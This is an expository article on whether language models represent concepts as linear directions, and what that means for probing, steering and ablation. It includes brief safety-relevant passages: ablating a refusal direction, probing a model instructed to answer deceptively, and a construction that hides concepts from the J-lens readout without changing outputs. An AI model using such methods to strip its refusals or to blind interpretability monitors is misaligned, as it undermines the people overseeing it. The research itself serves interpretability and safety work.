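# Whether neural networks represent concepts linearly, and what this means for probing and steering

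## What it means for a concept to be represented linearly

A language model is a neural network that converts text into long lists of numbers and uses them to compute a probability for each possible next word. Researchers study these lists to learn how the model gets from its input to its output. Many assume that a concept, such as whether a request is harmful, corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. It includes several claims, some of which can be true while others are false. Tools that look for harmful content inside a model rely on different parts of the hypothesis from tools that change a model's behaviour without retraining.

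### Activations and the tools that work on them

Current chatbots run on transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the network has one vector for each token, called the token's activation and written h below. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, h has 4,096 entries. The arithmetic for distances, angles, lines and planes is the same in 4,096 dimensions as in three, though nobody can picture such a space.

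A transformer layer does not replace the activation it receives. It computes a vector and adds it on:

h(after) = h(before) + output of the layer

The residual stream is a running total of vectors in a transformer. Each layer applies a non-linear function to the total so far and adds the result. People often call the architecture linear because of the addition, but *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on transformer design, objects to this because the functions are non-linear. Adding a vector at layer 10 therefore also changes every later layer's contribution, in ways that no simple formula can predict. Whether concepts lie along directions has to be tested empirically, because the architecture doesn't determine it.

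A direction is a line through activation space, given by a vector v whose length doesn't matter. In the formulas below, v has length 1 unless it is a difference in means. The dot product v·h, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, measures how far an activation h extends along v. Several directions together span a flat region called a subspace.

| Tool | Formula | Purpose |
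|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | s = w·h + b | Scores an activation; a score above zero counts as "concept present". The weights w and the constant b come from labelled examples. |
| Difference in means | v = (mean of h with the concept) − (mean of h without it) | Finds a direction by averaging alone. |
| Steering vector | h′ = h + αv | Pushes the activation along v while the model runs; α sets the strength. |
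| Directional ablation | h′ = h − (v·h)v | Deletes whatever the activation has along v. |
| Sparse autoencoder | h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … | Rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions d from a large learned dictionary. |

To train a probe, someone has to name the concept in advance and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder trains on unlabelled activations. It learns thousands of directions and reconstructs each activation from only a handful of them, setting nearly all the strengths f to zero. Someone then has to work out what each direction represents.

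### The tools in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has only two entries, with harmful requests clustered around (2, 1) and harmless ones around (−2, 1). A vertical line between the clusters separates them, so a probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 classifies every request correctly. The difference in means is (4, 0), which points in the same direction as w. That direction also works for steering and ablation. Subtracting (4, 0) from a harmful activation moves it into the harmless cluster, and ablating along (1, 0) sets the first entry to zero, which merges the two clusters.

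In a different layout, the first entry is near +1 when a request is to bring something about and near −1 when it is to prevent something. The second is near +1 when that thing is bad, such as a theft, and near −1 when it is good, such as a rescue. Helping a theft (1, 1) and preventing a rescue (−1, −1) are harmful, while preventing a theft (−1, 1) and helping a rescue (1, −1) are harmless, a pattern logicians call exclusive-or.

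No straight line separates the harmful clusters from the harmless ones. A linear probe gives each point h the score w·h + b. The two harmful clusters sit at opposite corners, so their w·h terms cancel and their scores add up to 2b. The same is true of the two harmless clusters. A perfect probe would need the harmful total to be above zero and the harmless total below it, which is impossible because the totals are equal. A line can classify at most three of the four clusters correctly, for example by cutting off only the corner (1, 1). With clusters of equal size, that gives 75% accuracy, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the network encodes the concept linearly but noisily. A classifier that can multiply the two entries of h makes no mistakes, because their product is +1 for every harmful cluster and −1 for every harmless one.

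The other tools go wrong here in less obvious ways. Both groups have their mean at (0, 0), so the difference in means is the zero vector, which has no direction. Ablating along (1, 0) moves each harmful cluster onto a harmless one, so no classifier, linear or not, can tell them apart. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that (1, 0) is the harmfulness direction, when it only encodes whether a request seeks to cause something or prevent it.

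If a later layer computes the product and stores it as a third entry, a probe that reads only that entry separates the groups perfectly. A concept can therefore be represented linearly at one layer even if it wasn't at an earlier one.

### From word arithmetic to a named hypothesis

The idea of concepts as directions began with word vectors. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that if they took a language model's vector for "king", subtracted the vector for "man" and added the vector for "woman", the result was close to the vector for "queen". The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" seemed to act as a gender direction that one could add to the vectors for other words.

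Early on, researchers disagreed about how far this generalised. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75% of analogy questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). Its accuracy fell below 30% on BATS, a larger set of analogies that Anna Gladkova and colleagues introduced in 2016. Early analogy tests also raised the vectors' scores by excluding the question's own words from the possible answers. Because of criticism of this practice, Zhang and McCoy (2026) kept those words in when they ran their own analogy tests in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*.

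Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, carried the idea from words to whatever a network computes. They called a representation linear when each feature, their word for a concept, has its own direction W and the activation is a weighted sum:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Here x₁ is the strength of the first concept in the current input, and so on. Such a sum can represent more concepts than the space has dimensions, provided the directions overlap only slightly and few concepts occur at once. This is called superposition. Only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear, so the strengths themselves may be highly non-linear functions of the text. Elhage and colleagues also noted that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. For example, the exclusive-or layout is linear for "cause or prevent" and for "bad or good",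 but not for "harmful".

The phrase spread fast after 2022. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar in December 2025 and found 2 new papers that used it in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Three older papers bring the total to 612. The earliest, from 1976, was about how people picture numbers along a line. These counts measure how widely the phrase is used and provide little information about the evidence for the hypothesis. The survey also groups papers by how they use the hypothesis, and by far the largest group is papers that assume it to justify a linear tool.

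### Several claims under one name

Researchers have studied at least three distinct things under the name "linear representation hypothesis", according to *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker set out to learn whether the hypothesis was true, but soon gave that up and asked what it means instead.

The hypothesis is ambiguous about how many concepts it covers. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which some or many of the features a network uses correspond to directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority do. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considered the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative. Finding many examples of linear features does not establish the strong form. A system may also act on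 something it does not explicitly represent. For example, a chess program can prefer one move to another because of a deep search of continuations, even though no component stores the reason. The distinction matters in practice because a plan to list every feature of a model and check each for danger requires something close to the strong form, while a probe for harmfulness requires only that harmfulness correspond to a direction.

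In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) try to make a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis testable. They postulate that h = Az holds for every input, where the columns of A are the directions and z lists their strengths, only a few of which are above zero. They derive that larger sparse autoencoders should keep finding the most common concepts and add rarer ones. In two models that turn text into vectors for search and comparison, about 70% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their features, against at most 15% for a standard statistical baseline. Critics of sparse autoencoders had led people to expect less stability. But these results are limited evidence for the strong form, because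 a sparse autoencoder can only output sums of directions, and it could find the same stable directions in a network that stored part of its information in some other way.

The word "linear" is also ambiguous when applied to the concepts that do qualify. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), conceded that the 2022 definition had conflated two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah considered the second idea much deeper and divided it into two tenets, composition as addition and intensity as scaling. Composition as addition means that a network marks the presence of a concept by adding its vector, so feedback in an informal style gets the "feedback" vector plus the "informal" vector. Intensity as scaling means that the length of the added vector reflects the strength of the concept or the network's confidence in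 it, so an ambiguous reference to Monday gets a shorter Monday vector than a clear one. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) quotes both tenets in full and disputes them with steering experiments.

Adding together vectors for individual concepts does not preserve their order. Zhang and McCoy give the example of a small network that reverses sequences of digits. If its activation for 2, 1, 7 were just the sum of a vector for each digit, it would be identical to the activation for 2, 7, 1, and the network could not reverse both correctly. The sum can preserve order if "7 in third place" counts as its own concept, but language would then require an impractically large number of concepts, one for every word in every grammatical slot. Zhang and McCoy prefer to build each such vector from one part for the content and one for the position, so that the activation is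 still a sum of vectors.

Both of Olah's tenets allow a concept to occupy more than one direction. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), a study of how concepts form in training, states the hypothesis in terms of linear subspaces, which may have several dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found concepts that models represent on a circle, which requires two dimensions. Olah's account allows for these concepts because scaling any point on the circle traces a ray from the origin with a fixed meaning, so there is still a direction for a probe of that meaning to find. The number of dimensions matters a good deal for safety tools, because if harmfulness filled a five-dimensional subspace, ablating one direction would leave four.

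### Built from directions, readable by a probe

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that when an activation h is a sum of concept vectors, a linear probe cannot always read each concept back. They call the sum linear representation. Linear accessibility is the further condition that for each concept, some probe vector b gives a value b·h within a small error of the concept's true strength.

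The vector that represents a concept in an activation can point in a different direction from the probe that measures it. Suppose "harmful" has the vector (1, 0) and "medical" has the vector (1, 1). A text with strengths p and q for the two then has the activation (p + q, q). The probe that measures p exactly is (1, −1), because its dot product with the activation is (p + q) − q = p. Using this probe as a steering vector would raise the harmful strength by 2 but also lower the medical strength by 1, whereas adding (1, 0) would change only the harmful strength. An accurate probe can therefore change other concepts when used for steering, even if activations are exact sums of concept vectors.

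*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a nonlinear decoder recovers much more than any linear one. Two independent concepts, each present with probability p, share a single dimension, with h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that takes the positive part of h as the first concept and the negative part as the second errs only when both are present, because they then cancel. When p is 0.1, this decoder explains 89% of the variation in each concept. The best linear formula explains 50%, however rare the concepts are. A low linear score is therefore possible even when almost all of the information about a concept is present.

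That result is about recovering a concept's value. A classifier that only had to detect the first concept could use a threshold at h = ½, and it would be wrong in the same cases as the decoder, when both concepts occur together. Whether this representation counts as linearly readable depends on how one scores the reading.

### Readable by a probe, used by the model

The researcher adds the probe to the model, so its success shows that the activation contains information in a form the probe can read, but not whether the model's later layers use it. To find that out by steering, one has to look at the model's output, because adding αv to an activation raises its score along v by α times the squared length of v, whatever the model does next.

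In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether Llama-2-7B uses the directions that linear probes find for birth years. They fitted probes to predict a person's year of birth from the activation at the last token of the name. They then replaced one person's component along a probe's direction with another person's and had the model complete "was born in 19". If the model uses the direction, the predicted decade should move towards the second person's. With a probe fitted by ordinary least squares, which minimises only prediction error, the output barely moved, and the squared error against the second person's decade was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A ridge regression probe, which also penalises large weights, predicted birth years less accurately, but intervening along its direction cut the error to 7.1. A direction optimised for the intervention itself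 reached 6.4, so the model did have a usable direction that the most accurate probe had missed.

The cause lies in how regression sets weights. Along each principal axis of the activations,

weight = covariance with the target ÷ (variance along the axis + λ/n)

where λ is the ridge penalty and n the number of examples. With λ at zero, an axis along which activations hardly vary gets an enormous weight from a trace of accidental covariance. The Llama result flatters the plain probe somewhat, because Emneby and colleagues scored it on the same 8,000 prompts they had fitted it to, with 4,096 weights to play with. Their other test does not have this weakness. In a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, they used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, which leaves no sampling noise to fit. The plain probe still had about a fortieth of the ridge probe's prediction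 error and about a hundred times its intervention error.

A model can also use what a probe reads to varying degrees. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truth from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, while the model is instructed to answer deceptively. They decomposed the probe into sparse autoencoder features and ranked the features in two ways, by how closely they align with the probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to them. The top features on the two lists overlapped by about 12%. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random features.

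The gap is real but smaller than those figures suggest. The results were 10.5% against 5.9% over five repeats, and 12.2% against 8.5% on statements held out from the ranking. Features that only the probe ranked highly have a weak effect on this model, though still a clearly stronger one than random features.

Shi and colleagues arrange such findings on a scale of six claims. From lowest to highest, these are that (1) some decoder can extract the concept, (2) a stated kind of decoder can extract it, (3) the actual directions can be recovered, (4) a reconstruction can be swapped in without disturbing the model, (5) behaviour can be controlled through the concept, and (6) an account correctly predicts the effects of new interventions. A linear probe supports the second claim. Successful steering or ablation bears on the fifth only if the behaviour changes through the pathway the researcher had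 in mind.

### A version one can test

Almost nothing counts against the weak form, which holds only that some features have directions. If a researcher finds a feature without one, a defender can reply that it was never among the "some", and Lee and colleagues treat that reply as the core of the problem. Supporting results are also hard to combine. Finding a direction for one concept is no evidence that another has one, and studies may use the same word for different concepts. For example, "gender" means turning "king" into "queen" in one study and bias in sentences about nurses in another. Models also change, so a result for one network may not apply to its successor. The strong form is far easier to refute, because one solid counterexample disproves the claim that all features have directions, though not the claim that the vast majority do.

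Earlier formal work did not remove the difficulty. Kiho Park and colleagues had distinguished a shared subspace, measurement by a probe and intervention by an added vector, and had united them through a special measure of angles, the causal inner product, but only for a model's last layer. Lee and colleagues therefore replace the general question with a local one. A claim about linear representation must name a model, a layer or other location, a concept and a dataset. Naming the concept includes a rule for labelling inputs, a measure of error and a tolerance. The claim then has two clauses:

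- Formation: there are weights W and a constant b such that the average error of Wh + b, over inputs from the dataset's distribution, stays within the tolerance.
- Use: given that, a specified intervention on the representation produces the corresponding change in the model's output.

For harmfulness, a claim of the first kind might be that in a given chat model, at layer 15 and the last token of the request, a linear probe correctly labels at least 95% of requests from a given source. An experiment could disprove this. Specifying the measure of error settles cases such as the two concepts in one dimension, which fail a squared-error test but pass a yes-or-no test. Specifying the exact concept matters just as much. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes classify discs well as "mine or yours" but poorly as "black or white", because a disc's colour is an exclusive-or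 of whose turn it is and whether the disc is "mine or yours".

Applying the definition requires some judgement. In 4,096 dimensions a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of a few thousand examples, even a random one, so the formation clause is informative only when tested on fresh data. A failure under the use clause may be due to the chosen intervention, as with the birth-year probe. Because W may have several rows, a concept on a circle can pass, given a suitable target, although the survey counts circles as counterexamples to the strong form. Passing the formation clause also doesn't show that a straight boundary is the best one, since a probe can meet its tolerance on activations where a classifier with a curved boundary would make half as many mistakes.

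## Mathematical arguments about when representations are linear

A transformer's design makes concepts easier to use when they lie along directions, although it does not force them to. Later components read the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and passes the result through a non-linear function. If harmfulness has its own direction, one neuron can respond to it in a single step. Elhage and colleagues gave this as a reason to expect linear representations, since one neuron could not do the same for a concept stored in some other way.

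This argument is about how much computation retrieval takes, since a network can still use something like the exclusive-or layout with one extra layer. Lee and colleagues describe the idea that networks tend to use layouts that need little computation for retrieval as largely speculative. A stronger conclusion requires premises about what the network has to output or how it learns.

### Word pairs and the output formula

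At the end of the network, a language model scores each possible next token y by taking the dot product of its last activation h with a vector u(y), the token's unembedding vector. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

P(y) = exp(h·u(y)) ÷ (sum of exp(h·u(y′)) over all tokens y′)

Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" cancels the sum and leaves

log [P(queen) ÷ P(king)] = h·(u(queen) − u(king))

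The right-hand side is a linear probe without a constant term, so the choice between any two tokens is always linearly readable at the last layer. This follows from the algebra alone and would hold in an untrained network.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines a concept by its counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The paper assumes that the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors points in the same direction, g, for every such pair. Under this assumption, g measures the concept whichever pair the model is choosing between. A trained probe may also pick up correlated concepts. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for gender could partly detect French, whereas g would not.

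To change only gender, steering must add a different vector v, with v·g > 0, where g is the direction for gender, and v·g′ = 0 for the direction g′ of every other concept that can vary independently of gender. Park, Choe and Veitch prove that adding v raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "roi" over "king". They call concepts that can vary independently of each other causally separable. Gender and English-or-French are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English-or-French and English-or-Russian are not.

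So far the vectors g and v have no obvious relation, and ordinary angles don't establish one. Suppose we multiply the first entry of every last-layer activation by 10 and divide the first entry of every unembedding vector by 10. The angles between concept directions change, but the dot products between activations and unembedding vectors don't, so the predictions and training loss stay the same. Training depends on these vectors only through the predictions, so the training objective doesn't determine which angles are correct.

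Park, Choe and Veitch therefore measure angles with a causal inner product, meaning any inner product that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. It has the form ⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀMy, and they estimate the matrix M from the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. This estimate assumes that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French gives little information about whether it refers to a man. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, multiplying g by M gives v, so one set of word pairs provides both a probe and a steering vector.

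In Llama-2-7B, they found shared directions for gender, plurals, translation and several other concepts, though not for the relation between a thing and its parts. The method is hard to extend to safety concepts. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that truthfulness does not map to specific token pairs, and that one pair can differ in several concepts at once. Harmfulness has the same problem, because no list of word pairs differs only in harmfulness. A later paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal. It tests the framework on more than 900 concepts from the lexical database WordNet, but these can still be defined by listing words.

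### What training adds

Park, Choe and Veitch assume parallel differences, while Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) try to derive them in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. In their deliberately simple model of language, a text fixes the values of some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. The open values are chosen at random, and the complete list of values determines the next token. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty and leaves gender open, so the next token is "king" or "queen".

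The first of two arguments for linearity uses the odds the model learns. If the odds between a concept's two values are the same in every context that leaves the concept open, and don't depend on the values of other concepts, then the word differences for that concept are parallel, except in a part of the space that the theorem sets aside. Statistically independent concepts meet this condition, but concepts in real text usually don't. For example, the odds of "he" against "she" depend heavily on whether the sentence is about a nurse or a bishop.

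The other route needs no such match. It relies on gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its errors. When the context fixes the gender, the word for the other gender should have a probability of almost zero, as "king" should after a text about a female ruler and "queen" after a text about a male ruler. If δ is u(queen) − u(king), then h·δ must be very large for the female context and very negative for the male one, so δ acts as the weights of a classifier that separates the two contexts. Under the loss function that Jiang and colleagues use, gradient descent is known to turn δ towards the direction that separates the contexts by the widest margin. The difference between "woman" and "man" must separate the same two contexts, so it turns towards the same direction.

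That theorem holds the context vectors fixed. If gradient descent instead trains the context and word vectors together, starting from vectors that are perpendicular and equally long, the difference between the two contexts also lines up with the word differences. The measuring and steering vectors then coincide, and ordinary angles become meaningful, although the training objective alone does not guarantee this.

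Jiang and colleagues simulated three to seven concepts with randomly generated dependencies between them. The differences between word vectors for the same concept were still nearly parallel, with an average cosine of at least 0.97. However, the proofs replace the transformer with a lookup table that gives every context and every word a freely adjustable vector, and the gradient descent theorems cover only a subproblem of next-token prediction. Llama-2-7B fits the prediction loosely. The average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned better with related word-level directions than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were well below those in the simulations.

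### The last-layer limit

Both theories require each token's score to be a single dot product with h, which is true only when h is the final activation. An activation at layer 15 of 32 still passes through 17 non-linear layers, so the log-odds of two tokens are not a linear function of it, and neither set of theorems applies.

Yet experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. In the studies that Lee and colleagues review, probing and steering for sentiment peak in the middle layers and then decline. Probes for time and place plateau about halfway through. A broad comparison that included refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness found layer 15 best in a model with 28 layers. The non-linear representations in the survey turned up most often at the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. Proposed explanations of why middle layers give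 better representations in general do not explain why those representations should be linear. A paper that cites the softmax theorems to justify a harmfulness probe at layer 15 is therefore relying on a result about a different part of the network.

### Perpendicular by default

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. This weakens one piece of evidence for the causal inner product, which is that directions for unrelated concepts come out nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two random vectors in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d. When d is 4,096, that is 0.016, and nearly all random pairs lie within three degrees of a right angle. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2024) found that the reported geometry appears practically everywhere, including where it should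 not. Whitening, which rescales a cloud of vectors to have the same spread in every direction, can also make random vectors nearly perpendicular, and the estimated causal inner product involves this kind of rescaling.

The objection also applies to the work on categories. One prediction there is that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal", and the cosine between them is close to zero. Replacing the "animal" vector with a random vector r, as a control, gives a cosine far from zero. But the control would give this result whatever the model had learned, because r is nearly perpendicular to the "mammal" vector m, so (m − r)·r is about −r·r. If m and r have equal length, the cosine is about −0.7.

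Yao, Li and Liu (2026) reply in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that naming an inner product at least makes the dispute a precise question of which inner product supports the claim. That seems right, but it doesn't restore the evidence. The parallel differences are stronger evidence. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost never parallel, so if the difference for a new word pair matches the average of the other pairs, chance is a poor explanation.

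### How many concepts fit

Near-perpendicularity is also what makes superposition possible, and here the mathematics applies to any layer, because it does not involve softmax at all. Garg and colleagues suppose that an activation is an exact sum of concept vectors and ask how many dimensions d it takes to store m concepts, of which at most k are present in any one text, so that one can read every strength back within a fixed error. The answer depends on who does the reading:

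| Readout | Dimensions, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Any decoder, including non-linear ones | k log(m/k) is enough |
| One linear probe per concept | k² log m is enough, and (k² ÷ log k) log(m/k) is necessary |

The bounds for linear probes are new, but the row for non-linear decoders gives a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering signals that are mostly zeros from few measurements. The non-linear decoder searches for the set of strengths that has the smallest total size among those that reproduce the activation.

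In both rows, m appears only inside a logarithm, so the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The number of dimensions needed grows much faster with the number of concepts present at once. Going from 10 to 100 concepts per text multiplies it by roughly 100 for linear probes (somewhat less by the lower bound) and by 10 or less for the non-linear decoder.

To show that k² log m is enough, Garg and colleagues pick concept vectors at random and use each vector as its own probe. Each probe then also picks up a little of every other concept present, in proportion to the overlap between the two vectors. If each overlap is below ε/k, the k concepts in a text add an error of at most ε. By this argument, 4,096 dimensions can hold a million concepts with errors below one half, but the guarantee holds only for texts with up to four concepts. It covers the worst case,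 in which all the errors add in the same direction. With 100 concepts of strength 1 and random overlaps, the typical error is only about 0.16. Even so, roughly 700 of the million probes would read above one half for absent concepts, which is a problem for anyone scanning a model for rare dangerous ones.

The lower bound shows that no other arrangement avoids the k². The proof uses a square table of how strongly each probe responds to each concept vector. Because the probes and concept vectors have d dimensions, the table has rank at most d, and a low-rank table with ones along its diagonal must have some large entries elsewhere. Garg and colleagues apply this to every sufficiently large subset of the concepts and conclude that some probe responds appreciably to at least 2k concepts other than its own. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction, so a text that contains just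 those k concepts shifts the reading by more than the permitted error. Nearly the same bound applies when concepts are yes-or-no and a probe's reading only has to fall on the right side of a threshold. Giving each probe a constant and an increasing activation function, as in a single neuron, does not help.

As with the two concepts that shared one dimension, a non-linear probe's advantage does not prove that the network stores the concept along a curve. But real text may not contain the awkward combinations that the bound depends on, so the theorem does not determine how large the advantage will be in practice.

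In the same paper, Garg and colleagues also show that the angles between concept vectors don't reliably indicate how the concepts relate. They construct a code in which all the concept vectors point in nearly the same direction, all the probes point in nearly the same direction, and each probe is nearly perpendicular to the concept it reads. To do this, they add one large shared component to every concept vector and another, perpendicular to the first, to every probe. The code still works because neither component affects the readings. Such codes require long vectors. If all concept vectors and probes have length close to 1 and the error is small, each probe has to line up with its concept, and different concepts have to be nearly perpendicular.

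### Why a probe's weights are not a displacement

A steering vector is a displacement from one activation to another, whereas a probe's weights are a rule for scoring activations. In code, both are lists of the same length (for example, 4,096 numbers), so they are easy to swap, but they transform differently when the coordinates change.

In the earlier example, a stretch multiplies the first entry of every activation by ten. A displacement of (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), while a probe with weights (1, 1) must become (0.1, 1) to keep its scores the same. The displacement and the probe weights were identical before the stretch and are about 79 degrees apart after it, even though the network's behaviour need not have changed. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule, except the one that sends everything to zero, converts probe weights into displacements consistently under all invertible linear changes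 of coordinates. Converting them requires choosing a measure of lengths and angles, and the result depends on that choice. The "group action" in their title specifies which changes of coordinates count as leaving the representation the same, and they want every claim about linear representation to include one.

Yao and colleagues accept that a trained network comes with one particular set of coordinates, so its angles are facts about it, but they say that these facts belong to that training run until someone shows that they are stable across others. How freely the coordinates can change without changing the model's function also depends on the part of the network. An attention head compares two vectors, a query and a key, by their dot product. Stretching all the keys along one direction and shrinking all the queries along it to match leaves every dot product unchanged, so in a standard head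 the angle between two keys can change without changing the function the model computes. This change does not affect the residual stream, where many models also rescale each activation by its ordinary length before reading it, so ordinary lengths affect the computation there.

Yao and colleagues apply their standard to a 2024 study of refusal by Andy Arditi and colleagues, which used the same difference in means for steering and for directional ablation. Steering depends on the vector's length, while ablation depends only on the line it lies along. Both interventions worked, and Arditi and colleagues counted both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues think that conclusion is stronger than either result establishes. Their complaint is fairly narrow, since a vector determines its line, but a successful ablation doesn't show how long the steering vector should be.

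The difference between a probe and a displacement shows up even with a single concept and no change of coordinates. Suppose harmful and harmless requests form two equally large, bell-shaped clouds in two dimensions. The harmful mean minus the harmless mean is (1, 0), and within each cloud the covariance matrix is

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

Each entry has a variance of 1, and the two entries tend to rise and fall together. For clouds like these, the linear probe with the fewest errors has weights proportional to the inverse of Σ times the difference in means:

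w = Σ⁻¹(1, 0) = (1 ÷ 0.36) × (1, −0.8)

So the best probe points along (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away from the difference in means. The second entry has the same average in both clouds, so it can't separate them by itself, but it does help estimate the noise in the first entry. When the second entry is unusually high, the first is probably too high as well, and subtracting 0.8 times the second removes much of that noise. Along (1, 0), the means are 1 apart and the standard deviation is 1, so the best threshold classifies 69% of requests correctly. Along (1, −0.8), the means are still 1 apart but the standard deviation falls to 0.6, and accuracy rises to 80%.

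For steering, (1, 0) is the better direction. Adding it to the harmless requests moves their cloud exactly onto the harmful one. Adding (1, −0.8) raises the first entry by the same amount but also lowers the second by 0.8, although the two clouds do not differ in that entry. This shift goes against the correlation between the entries, so the activations end up where few real ones lie. In this example, multiplying the displacement (1, 0) by Σ⁻¹ gives the direction of the probe, (1, −0.8). In Park, Choe and Veitch's theory, an inverse covariance matrix also converts between measuring and steering directions, but it is computed from the unembedding vectors rather than the activations.

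Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding probe weights to an activation a "type mismatch" and offer a remedy for the last layer. Each activation there has a partner, the average of the unembedding vectors weighted by the probabilities that the activation gives their tokens. Their method, dual steering, adds the probe's weights to this partner and then finds the activation that corresponds to the result. They prove that, among all activations with the desired probe score, this one changes the model's output probabilities least, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. In one example, they used a probe for third-person verbs on Gemma-3-4B, with a prompt that ends "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". With ordinary addition, the unrelated token "to" gained a lot of probability at an intermediate stage. Dual steering moved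 probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". The proof requires a softmax directly after the activation, so it does not cover the middle layers, where most people steer.

### Curves made of straight parts

Sums of fixed concept vectors can form straight or curved shapes, depending on how the vectors' strengths are related. For example, suppose two perpendicular concept vectors have positive strengths a and b. If a and b vary independently, the activations fill a flat wedge. If the data always has a + b = 1, they lie on a straight segment. If it always has a² + b² = 1, they lie on a quarter of a circle, and adding two vectors that point the opposite way completes the circle. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to describe activations as lying on a manifold, a possibly curved surface within activation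 space, which is the sum of straight parts and curved parts.

A geometric test for separating linear from curved content uses tangent spaces. The tangent space at a point on a manifold is the flat space of directions in which one can move a little without leaving the manifold. If an activation is a concept vector times a strength, raising the strength moves the activation along that vector, so the activation lies within its own tangent space. On a circle centred at the origin, movement along the circle is perpendicular to the activation, so projecting the activation onto the tangent space gives zero. For other curves, the projection usually removes part of the activation. Splitting each activation into a part inside its tangent space and a part perpendicular to it should therefore roughly separate linear from curved content, without knowing the concepts in advance.

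Mackey and colleagues checked this on a small network with 16-dimensional activations, trained both to add numbers modulo 53 and to reproduce a list of eight values, most of them zero. The network stored the numbers on two circles and the list along directions. When they kept only the tangent part of each activation, the network still reproduced the list almost perfectly, but its addition fell to chance. Keeping only the perpendicular part preserved the addition but badly damaged the list. The split was very clean, but the conditions favoured the method, since the network had enough dimensions to keep everything perpendicular and its circles were nearly perfect. Even here, the split was noisier when they estimated the tangent space from neighbouring activations instead of following small changes of the input through the network.

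They then applied the method to three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and found most of the interpretable content in the tangent part, with exceptions in tasks known to involve curved shapes. The finding favours the linear picture, but they measured interpretability with the J-lens, a linear map that one would expect to do better on linear content. The J-lens multiplies an activation by the network's average derivative from that layer to the last and converts the result into token scores.

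The paper also exposes a weakness in the J-lens as a safety tool. The J-lens uses derivatives, which describe how the network would respond to small changes in every direction, including those that lead to activations no real text produces. Mackey and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, one can change how the network responds to such activations, and therefore the J-lens readout, without changing its outputs on real text. They trained a small add-on that erased chosen concepts from a model's readout while leaving the model's outputs unchanged. Linear probes do not have this weakness, since they depend only on activations that occur in practice.

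### Linearity and frequency in the training data

None of these arguments predicts which concepts a given model will represent linearly. For facts, how often the training data mentions them is a good predictor. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as a country's capital or a company's chief executive. For each relation, they used eight examples to fit a single matrix and constant that turn the model's middle-layer activation for the subject ("France") into the last-layer activation from which it produces the object ("Paris"). They then used the fitted matrix and constant to edit a subject's activation to try to make the model give a different subject's answer, and recorded how often this worked.

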